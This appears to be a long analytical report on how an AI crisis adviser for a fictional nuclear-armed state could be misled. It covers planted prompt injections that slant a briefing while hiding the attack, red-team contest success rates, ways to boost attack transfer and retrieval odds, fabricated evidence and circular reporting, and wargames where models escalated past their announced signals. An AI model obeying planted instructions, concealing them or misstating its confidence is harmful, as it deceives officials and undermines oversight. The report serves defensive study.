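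A closed network prevents Teskia from adding text directly to the store and makes it hard to test whether a planted document works. If people choose each import, they may also reject strange sites that an open search would have returned. These are real advantages, but Zou and colleagues succeeded without querying the system they attacked, and Teskia could practise on a similar commercial model.

Isolation also delays corrections. Hershkovitz cites research estimating that an attacker could get altered text into at least 6.5% of the documents in a periodic copy of English Wikipedia. Editors may fix the live page within hours, but a closed network that held such a copy would keep the false version until the next import. Human analysts may not catch the mistake because, as Hershkovitz points out, people and AI systems often draw on the same public sources. An officer who checked the adviser's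 answer against that copy of Wikipedia would find the same false text.

### False content in crises between nuclear-armed states

The public record contains many false items that circulated during crises, but senior officials are known to have believed only a few of them. An opinion article on AI and nuclear escalation, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does, but the excerpt gives no example.

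The clearest example of a false story reaching a senior official dates from December 2016, when a website called AWD News published an invented threat, attributed to Israel's defence minister, to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said publicly that the threat was fictitious. The article had named the minister as Moshe Yaalon, who had left office seven months earlier, so a quick check would have exposed it. There is no public evidence that the story changed the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

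Much more false content circulated when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. An altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, apparently admitting the loss of two fighter jets. People shared video game scenes as combat footage, and Indian television channels reported a naval attack on Karachi that never happened. Any system that summarised news and social media that week could have picked up these stories. A blocklist of suspicious websites would not have stopped the television reports, because they came from established broadcasters.

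Their effect on the two governments is largely unknown. The public record does not show that the Chaudhry video reached anyone deciding on military action, or that it changed a decision if it did. One fabrication from the same conflict did reach a senior politician. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by citing a front page of Britain's Daily Telegraph, which journalists at the Pakistani newspaper Dawn showed was fake. It flattered his own side and came too late to affect the fighting, but no one on his staff stopped him from repeating it to a national legislature.

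## How can a document give the model instructions?

Prompt injection works when a model carries out an instruction planted in a document as if it had come from the officer or the system's developers. It can work even if no one believes the document, whereas the fake front page that Ishaq Dar cited worked because he believed it.

### Orders and evidence in one stream

The adviser's context is a single sequence of text, and the model processes every part of it with the same calculations. Any part, from the standing instructions to a retrieved passage, can therefore change the next word of the answer. The designers want this, because a passage about fuel lorries is useless if it can't affect what the model writes. But it also means that the standing instructions have no separate channel that gives them authority over the rest of the text.

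Ordinary software has a similar weakness, but programmers found a reliable fix. A badly written website might paste whatever a visitor typed into a search box straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Careful programmers send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command first, then treats the text as data whatever it contains. This works because a database language has a strict grammar. English has no such grammar, and a reporter can quote any sentence that a general could use to give an order.

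Security specialists doubt that language models will get an equivalent fix. According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls prevention "impossible in the general case" in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

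Genuine intelligence documents also contain instructions, which makes the problem harder for a crisis adviser. An agency that loses confidence in a source may send a recall notice asking readers to stop relying on earlier reports. Orvana wants its adviser to take account of a real recall notice and ignore a forged one, but the two could have identical wording and differ only in who sent them. Unless software outside the model has checked the sender, the model can judge whether a notice is real only from its text and any other text it has been given.

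### What training changes

Developers can train a model on documents that contain planted instructions, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This makes the model less likely to follow such instructions, sometimes much less likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US developer Reflection AI, describes a test in which 11 models were given the same planted message, which posed as the user. Inkling 1T completed the attacker's goal in 43.4% of 949 trials, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. All the models ran inside the same software, so the difference probably came from the models themselves.

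*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) also attributes resistance to training. The researchers varied the standing instructions given to two versions of Claude Sonnet. One variant encouraged the model to follow any notices it found on a web page, and even then no attack succeeded. However, each model had only 24 trials, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

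Training relies on examples, and an attacker can write something unlike any of them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepts that training makes attacks much harder, but advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The 6,000 failures are weak evidence about the chances of an adversary that spends a year looking for a new method. If those attempts were a random sample of all future attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but such an adversary would not choose its attacks at random.

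### A briefing altered without any visible action

Prompt injection does not require an attacker to break into a computer network or have a password. Orvana's own adviser reads the planted text with its ordinary permissions, and the security logs show a normal question, search and answer. By contrast, someone who breaks into a network usually needs a stolen password or a software flaw, which engineers can repair. The intruder may also leave traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or a program that should not be running.

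Suppose that Teskia's exercise is cover for a real attack, and that Teskia wants Orvana's president to wait. On day 4 one of its 100 official statements and state media items contains an instruction addressed to AI systems. The item discusses the exercise at Halm, so retrieval selects it when the officer asks whether Teskia is preparing to launch. If the model follows the instruction, the briefing might change in any of these ways:

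| Part of the briefing | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Cites report 614 on the fuel lorries | Leaves report 614 out |
| Confidence | "Low confidence" that this is only an exercise | "High confidence" that this is only an exercise |
| Options | Dispersing some launchers comes first, waiting comes third | Waiting comes first, dispersal comes third |

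The altered briefing may contain no false statement about the world. It cites only real reports and still lists every option, and only its confidence level is wrong. The president cannot check that level against a photograph, because it is a judgement. The adviser also has not done anything that a security team would normally look for, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

An officer could find the missing report by reading the 20 retrieved passages, though the adviser was supposed to spare officers that reading. Rerunning the question without the Teskian item would be quicker. But a model's answers vary between runs even when nobody interferes, so one different answer would not prove manipulation. The adviser may also have saved the false assessment in its memory, where it could shape the briefing on day 5 even if it never retrieves the Teskian item again.

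Real systems already do similar summarising. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes Osiris, a CIA tool that produces annotated summaries of open-source material for thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies. The paper warns that a model's mistakes in a summary could be catastrophic during armed conflict if the summary informs senior leaders. That warning concerns accidental errors, and the paper treats prompt injection mainly as a threat to classified information. Teskia's interference with the briefing would not leak any information, but it would produce the kind of faulty summary the paper warns about.

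### The competition published in March 2026

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public prompt-injection contest with British and US government institutes and several leading developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios used for the main results, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

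Each scenario began with an AI agent partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, repairing code or using a website. The participant controlled one piece of outside content that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the missing report 614, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote the text of a marketing email in the same inbox, trying to get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the summary still looked normal to the user.

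A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods mattered more. They also found weaknesses that many models shared. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

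The contest's conditions favoured attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which harmful action to aim for. The organisers asked vendors to switch off extra filters, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single exchange. They did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

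### What the judges counted as a success

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as marking the right email as read. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that included hiding the attack from the user, and the reply had to score above 7 on all of them. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two depended only on the text of the reply.

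In 39 of the 41 scenarios, an attack that made an agent write a misleading summary but didn't trigger the specified action would have counted as a failed attack. This matters a great deal for a crisis adviser, because it produces only text.

Slanting is also harder to measure. A program can check whether an email has been marked as read, but it can't tell whether a briefing gives too little weight to report 614 without some idea of what a fair briefing would say. Researchers would have to ask the same question many times with and without the planted instruction and compare the answers. Suppose the adviser expressed high confidence that the activity was an exercise in 30 of 100 clean runs and 45 of 100 manipulated ones. The instruction would have had a substantial effect, but nobody could tell which of the 45 briefings were the extra 15.

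It isn't clear whether slanting a summary is easier or harder than triggering an action. It may be easier, because leaving out a report or changing "low" to "high" looks like ordinary editing, and training against harmful actions may not cover it. But the attack fails if the model mentions the planted instruction in its answer, and robust models often revealed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the attack in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action much less often, and when it did, its reply concealed the attack only 24% of the time. An adviser that behaved like this might slant the briefing but include a line that alerted the staff.

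### Later rounds and current models

Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI. The clearest published figures for newer models come from system cards, the safety reports that developers release with their models. Schneier quotes a comparison from the Claude Opus 5 card, based on a Gray Swan test that allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the previous Opus model, 4.8, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most resistant model from another developer, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, according to The Decoder.

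These are real improvements, but the figures depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own results, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks through outside content had average success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% against the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna respectively. Sol did slightly worse than the other two there but much better on the Gray Swan test, where the rates for Terra and Luna were 30.4% and 43.9%.

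The adviser's task could matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface. It also reported that the later Opus 4.8 did worse in a coding test, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts before the developer added safeguards. Opus 4.8 may have done worse because the attacks were better.

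*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports less encouraging results. Attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when scored by a language-model judge, and 15.4% when scored by a simpler automatic check. The 19.6% average includes old models such as Claude 3 Haiku, but progress from one model to the next was uneven. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

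All these tests involved office work, coding or web use, and none measured whether an intelligence briefing had changed. They support only the broad conclusion that good current models resist most injected instructions but not all, and we can't use them to estimate a probability for Orvana.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack with a 0.5% success rate can still be a threat if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% each, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success. At 8.5%, the highest rate in the competition, eight attempts would be enough for an even chance.

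If attempts were independent, one failure would give no information about the next attempt, but published results show that they are not. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test using very strong attacks. The strength of those attacks explains why the single-attempt rate is far above the 0.5% from the open competition.

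| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The simple formula overestimates the danger in every row, and the gap for Opus 4.5 grows with the number of attempts. One reason is that the formula uses an average success rate, although some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the competition's 37 main scenarios. Suppose that every scenario received the same number of attempts and that attacks had no chance of success in the other 24. The overall success rate of 0.5% would then imply a rate of about 1.4%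 in the 13 vulnerable scenarios. After 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario, the chance of at least one success would be about 33%, instead of the 63% given by the formula. If Orvana's adviser resembled one of the other 24, further attempts would achieve nothing.

Attempts also resemble one another, so an attacker who keeps rewording an idea that the model has learned to resist will probably keep failing.

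For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. An attacker who reused a text that had worked once would have far better odds than the 0.5% average. Reflection AI reports that individual attacks on its Beam model seldom worked in Gray Swan's automated test, but that a persistent search, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, could still succeed in most scenarios.

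### Attacking a system without seeing its answers

Participants in the competition could see how the agent responded, revise the attack and try again. They made about four attempts for each one they submitted to the judges. Teskia would get no such feedback from a classified adviser. It would not know the adviser's standing instructions, which model Orvana used, or what other passages would appear beside its own. It could watch whether Orvana raised its alert level, but the president might do that for many other reasons.

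Many planted documents would never count as attempts, because retrieval has to select them first. If Teskia planted 200 documents and one in ten reached the model's context, it would have 20 attempts. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, down from 63% if all 200 had reached the model.

Practice on a similar commercial model could make up for some of this. In the competition, the 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44–81% on every other model. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A text that had beaten a robust public model might therefore have a fair chance against an unfamiliar one. But these tests changed only the model and kept the scenario the same, while Teskia would have to guess at both.

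One planted document can also produce many attempts. If officers ask about Halm 50 times a day and retrieval selects the same Teskian item each time, the model reads the instruction 50 times. Because these attempts are similar, an instruction that fails once will often keep failing, but a later attempt may still succeed because the questions and the other passages change. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low success rates matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

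Failure would do Teskia more harm than it did the competitors. A failed instruction stays in Orvana's document store, where an analyst or a search program may find it, and planting 200 documents would give the staff 200 chances to find one. Unlike ordinary propaganda, the text would be hard to explain as anything but an attempt to interfere with Orvana's systems during a nuclear crisis.

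## How does fabricated evidence mislead a model?

Unlike a planted instruction, a false report can pass for gossip or an honest mistake. If Orvana's analysts learned that no lorries had entered Halm, they might conclude only that the cousin was wrong. The model can be misled just by doing its job, which is to read reports and adjust its assessment to fit them.

### Training knowledge and supplied text

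A model's answer draws on what it learned in training, which stays fixed once training ends, and on the text in its context. Researchers call a disagreement between these two sources a context-memory conflict. Documents in the context can also contradict each other, which is an inter-context conflict.

Models are much more likely to follow false text when it is well written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments whose results seem to conflict. In 2021, researchers replaced a name in a genuine passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer from their training 47% of the time. In 2024, another team gave models fluent passages arguing for a wrong answer, and the models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test of GPT-5.2 on questions that the model should have answered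 from its training, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted what the model had learned.

Plausible falsehoods seem to mislead models more than obvious ones. *MillStone* (2025) summarises findings from ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. It reports that false claims that seemed reasonable and were close to a model's existing knowledge confused the model more than plain factual errors did, and that larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family.

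All these experiments rely on facts that the model already knows. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it for every wording of a question and rejects the alternatives. A model that finished training before day 1 cannot hold such a belief about what entered Halm on the night of day 3. The false report therefore contradicts no existing belief, so the published rates may understate how often false evidence misleads models about the previous night's events.

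Training gives a model background knowledge, such as how missiles are fuelled and how Teskia has run past exercises. This would help it detect a crude forgery, such as a report of lorries fuelling a missile that uses solid fuel. It wouldn't help against a forger who knows the same background and writes a story that fits it.

Developers could make a model rely more on its training, but that would create a different danger for Orvana. If Teskia had never attacked anyone, the model might dismiss the first genuine reports of an imminent attack, giving Orvana false reassurance even though no one had manipulated the model.

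### What instruction training does

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it to do what users ask, a step called instruction tuning. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested whether instruction tuning makes models more likely to accept false documents. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a particular wrong option. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph and measured how often it switched to that option after reading the paragraph.

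On one set of general-knowledge questions, all four open models switched answers more often after instruction training. The rate rose from 44.7% to 88.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 73.3% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons are rough because the base models needed a different prompt format and could answer a different set of questions.

The label on the document also mattered. Chat software marks each piece of text as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model itself. GPT-4o accepted 55.6% of the false paragraphs when they were labeled as the user's and 27.6% when they were labeled as the assistant's. Before instruction training, all four open models were most likely to accept a false paragraph under the assistant label. Afterwards, all but Qwen2.5-7B were most likely to accept one under the user label. Report 614 might therefore have more influence if an officer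 pastes it into the chat than if the system retrieves it, though Han and colleagues didn't test the separate label that many current systems use for search results.

The study also tested a warning that told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document appeared to be wrong. Acceptance fell by about 69% in GPT-4o and 20% in GPT-4o mini, and barely changed in the open models. The open models were small and all six models are now old, so a current model might respond better. But the warning depends on the model having relevant knowledge, and the model has none about what happened at Halm last night.

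### The MisBelief study

In January 2026, Wan, Wu and colleagues published the most detailed test of fabricated evidence, *The Facade of Truth*. Their test set, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims on eight subjects. To build it, they took real news articles and had GPT-4.1 write a false claim based on each. Easy claims contradicted well-known facts, medium claims mixed true context with invented details, and hard claims stayed close to the article but shifted its logic or left out something important.

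GPT-4.1 then wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, and criticised and rewrote them for up to five rounds. One claim held that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first piece of evidence was a comment from someone surprised to hear it. By the third round it had become a report that Chile's national broadcaster had interviewed local astronomers about the disruption.

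Across the whole set, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of evidence containing a date from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share naming one of five major news organisations from 0.8% to 26.5%. These details make the evidence look sourced, but the cited interviews and reports don't exist. A reader who can't look up the broadcast has no way to tell, and Orvana's staff often can't look up the sources behind allied intelligence.

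To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues asked each model how far it believed the claim, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). They counted any score of 3 or below as a rejection. GPT-5's results were as follows:

| Claims | Score with no evidence | Score with first-draft evidence | Score after three rounds | Claims rejected, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 | 99.6% → 63.0% |
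| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.65 | 97.5% → 35.9% |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 95.3% → 25.6% |

The first drafts of the fabricated evidence hardly affected GPT-5, and on medium and hard claims they made it slightly more sceptical. Rewriting the evidence mattered much more than increasing its quantity, since a single piece from the third round raised GPT-5's average score by 85.4%.

Across seven models and all three levels of difficulty, scores rose by an average of 93.0%. (Wan and colleagues count Qwen-turbo twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.) This percentage is easy to misread because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0, so the scores themselves are more informative. For example, GPT-5's largest percentage rise, about 140%, was on the easy claims, but its average score there still ended below the midpoint.

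More capable models were not safer. GPT-5's final score on the hard claims was 3.91, compared with 3.39 for the much weaker Llama3-8B. Qwen-turbo's scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on than with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favour a coherent account over one that matches outside facts. That is plausible, but comparing one model in two modes is weak evidence for a general rule.

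The team repeated the test with 250 false claims that had really circulated. After five rounds of rewriting, scores rose by an average of 87.3% across four models, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 having invented the claims.

### From belief scores to advice

Wan and colleagues also tested whether fabricated evidence changes what a model recommends, which is what matters in a crisis adviser. They took 800 claims that GPT-5 first rejected but accepted after reading the evidence, and wrote an everyday question about each, such as whether to get vaccinated. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of these cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%.

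The paper's introduction describes the 29% as cases in which riskier guidance, such as urging immediate action, replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation. But the method measured only whether the advice changed, not whether it became riskier. GPT-5 rated how similar the two answers were, and a low enough rating counted as a change. Wan and colleagues report that harmful suggestions "frequently" replaced cautious ones, but they don't say how often. The sample also includes only claims on which the fabricated evidence had already worked, so 29% is not the rate for false claims in general.

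In the other 71% of cases, GPT-5 came to accept the false claim but gave much the same advice as before, so a model's stated belief in a document only imperfectly predicts what it will recommend.

### What the study leaves open

Some of the rise in scores may be reasonable. Wan and colleagues asked the models to judge each claim from the evidence provided, all of which supported it, and the models couldn't search for more. Two misinformation experts, working without search engines, also rated 89.5% of a sample of 200 pieces of evidence as at least moderately credible. A careful reader who saw only this evidence would probably have raised their scores too.

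MisBelief also contains no true claims, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes good evidence from bad or accepts any claim that comes with support. An adviser that ignored every report about Halm would do well on MisBelief but be useless to Orvana. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which researchers would ask a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false one, and with insufficient evidence. They would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't.

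The claims covered civilian subjects, including sport, health, business, politics and crime, and the results varied by subject. GPT-5 ended at 3.21 on hard health claims, compared with 4.08 on sport. Wan and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be more careful about health. Nobody has published a comparable figure for military claims, so it isn't clear whether a model would treat a report about missile fuel more like a health claim or a sports claim.

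### A defence that looks for intent

Fact-checking is little use against evidence that nobody can check, so Wan and colleagues propose a defence that looks at the evidence's purpose, called Deceptive Intent Shielding. Another model reads the claim and the evidence and explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs. The defence then puts a warning in front of the evidence before the main model or a person reads it.

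Warnings written by GPT-4.1 reduced belief scores by an average of 31.8%. GPT-5's score on the hard claims dropped from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave with no evidence. GPT-4.1 may have been unusually good at spotting the fake evidence because it had also written it. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B reduced scores by only 11.0%.

The bigger problem is that the defence may not detect deception at all. Wan and colleagues instructed the warning model to flag any evidence implying that the claim was true. To show that intent was detectable, they had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it recognised about 99% as supporting the claim, but honest evidence supports its claim too. They never ran the defence on true claims, so the lower scores could come from a general increase in suspicion.

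An adviser that doubted every alarming report would be dangerous in the version of the story where Teskia's attack is real. The defence might attach a warning to report 614 even if the report is an accurate sign of the attack, and the president might wait. Teskia would gain from anything that caused such doubt.

### How models judge sources

Human analysts often can't verify a report, so they ask who made it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models also consider the source. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. All the people, places and sources were fictional, so the models couldn't use knowledge from training to decide which table was right. In this respect, the test resembles a new crisis more closely than most tests do.

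Every model favoured information with a named source over information without one. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This is a sensible habit in ordinary life, but Teskia's defence ministry is a government agency. An adviser with the same tendency might rank the ministry's statement about Halm above a truthful witness's post. (The fictional agencies were neutral bodies such as civil registries, and the experiment didn't cover a government with a motive to lie.)

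Schuster and colleagues found that showing a social media user's table twice reversed the models' preference for the government's version. The shift averaged 30.0 percentage points when both copies came from the same user and 33.9 points when they came from different users. Naming both users above a single copy shifted the preference by only 6.2 points. Repeating the text therefore had far more effect than attributing it to a second user.

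Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2% in one small model. The models in this experiment were older and had to answer without reasoning first. In the test of deep-research agents published in July 2026, extra copies of a false document made little difference, so repetition alone may be a smaller problem in a modern adviser.

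Models also recognise a good source more easily than they make proper use of that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios to test the two abilities separately. In one test, two observers disagreed; one had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, separately, which account the evidence favoured. They then swapped the records and measured how far the model's choices moved. The last column comes from another test, which compared reports with separate origins with reports that shared one.

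| Model | Picked the observer with the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) | Change when reports had separate origins (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All five models almost always correctly identified the observer with the better record. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice because of the observers' records, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Changing more often isn't necessarily better, since an observer who is usually right can still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these disputes. But an officer who got a good answer from the adviser about which source was more reliable could not assume that the briefing reflected it.

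Asking a model to rate its sources before it answers may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which gpt-oss-20b first assessed how trustworthy its documents were. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### One source that looks like four

On day 5 an officer asks the adviser again whether Teskia is preparing to launch. Retrieval finds report 614, two allied summaries that mention fuel at Halm, and the adviser's own saved note that the launchers had been fuelled. All four originated with the cousin. Simple arithmetic shows how much damage such circular reporting can do.

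Suppose that before reading any of these, the staff put the chance of a launch at 5%. That is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a report like 614 is three times as likely to appear if Teskia is preparing to launch as if it is only holding an exercise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then multiplies the odds by three. If four reports are independent, each one triples the odds again:

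odds = (1/19) × 3⁴ = 81/19, which is a probability of 81/(81 + 19) = 81%

If all four repeat the cousin's story, the odds triple only once, to 3/19. The probability is then 3/22, or about 14%.

| Independent origins behind the four reports | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 | 81% |

The adviser can therefore quote every document accurately and still give the president a figure almost six times too high. The same mistake can produce false reassurance. The staff might begin with even odds of an attack and read four reports that each cut the odds by two-thirds. The probability of an attack would then be about 1% if the reports were independent, but 25% if they shared one source.

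When similar reports really are independent, treating them all as one would be just as bad, because the adviser would give 14% when the right answer was 81%. Schuster and colleagues similarly caution that removing duplicates is not easy in a realistic document store and is not appropriate without considering the sources.

To choose the right row of the table, the model would need to know several things that the text of the reports may not reveal:

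- who made the original observation behind each report, and how that person could have known
- whether anyone who passed it on added an observation of their own
- whether separate observers saw different signs of a launch or the same one
- whether someone could have planted or staged what they saw

Several witnesses to the same event can't raise the chance of a launch beyond what the event itself would justify. The table of past exercises that the adviser looked up on day 4 showed that Teskia fuelled its launchers in two of the last nine. If Teskia would always fuel them before a real launch, fuelling is 4.5 times as likely before a launch as during an exercise. Even certainty that the fuelling had happened would then raise the chance of a launch only from 5% to about 19%, so no number of honest witnesses to it could justify 81%. If a third country would have planted the story whether or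 not Teskia meant to attack, the story is equally likely either way, and the chance stays at 5%.

Similar wording is a poor substitute for knowing whether reports share a source. Allies rewrite the reports they receive, so copies can look different, while two people who independently watched the same lorries may describe them similarly.

Current models can respond to a shared origin when the text states it explicitly. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, two messengers delivered matching reports, and the text said whether these came from one original record or two. Having two records instead of one shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in the arrangement shown in the earlier table, the same distinction shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, so one good result doesn't show that a model will handle circular reporting reliably.

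An explicit rule for weighing evidence can also help. Zhang and colleagues gave the small Qwen3.5-9B model an organised record of who had observed what, and separate origins for the reports shifted its choices by 36.2 points. Adding the rule increased the shift to 58.2 points. In both conditions, the researchers had recorded where every report came from, but nobody had done this for the saved note about Halm.

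## How much does nuclear-crisis advice change with its inputs?

A false report about Halm matters only if it changes what the adviser recommends. Researchers have measured how much models' choices in nuclear crises change when someone sets a deadline, adds a sentence or switches the language. An adversary can influence some of these inputs. Teskia could, for example, issue an ultimatum or describe the dispute as a fight for survival. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a complete reversal, and the set-up of the task seems to matter more than any one sentence in it.

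This research began with wargames in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

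### Payne's simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then chose a signal announcing what it would do and the action it actually took. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and each had a score hidden from the models. Both sides moved at the same time, and territory generally shifted towards the side that had escalated further.

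Each model could see what its opponent had said and done over the previous five turns, and it rated the opponent's credibility.

| Model | Actions that matched its signal | Opponents rated its signals highly credible | Opponents rated them not credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The ratings roughly followed each model's record, but Claude's average didn't show how its behavior changed with the level of action. When it took low-level actions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear demonstrations and threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had this evidence but did not adapt.

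An adviser that judged Teskia's statements by their average accuracy would make the same mistake, because Teskia could tell the truth about a hundred small matters and lie about the launchers. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record, and this would fail if the observer had built up that record to exploit the trust it earned.

### What a deadline did

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with deadlines.

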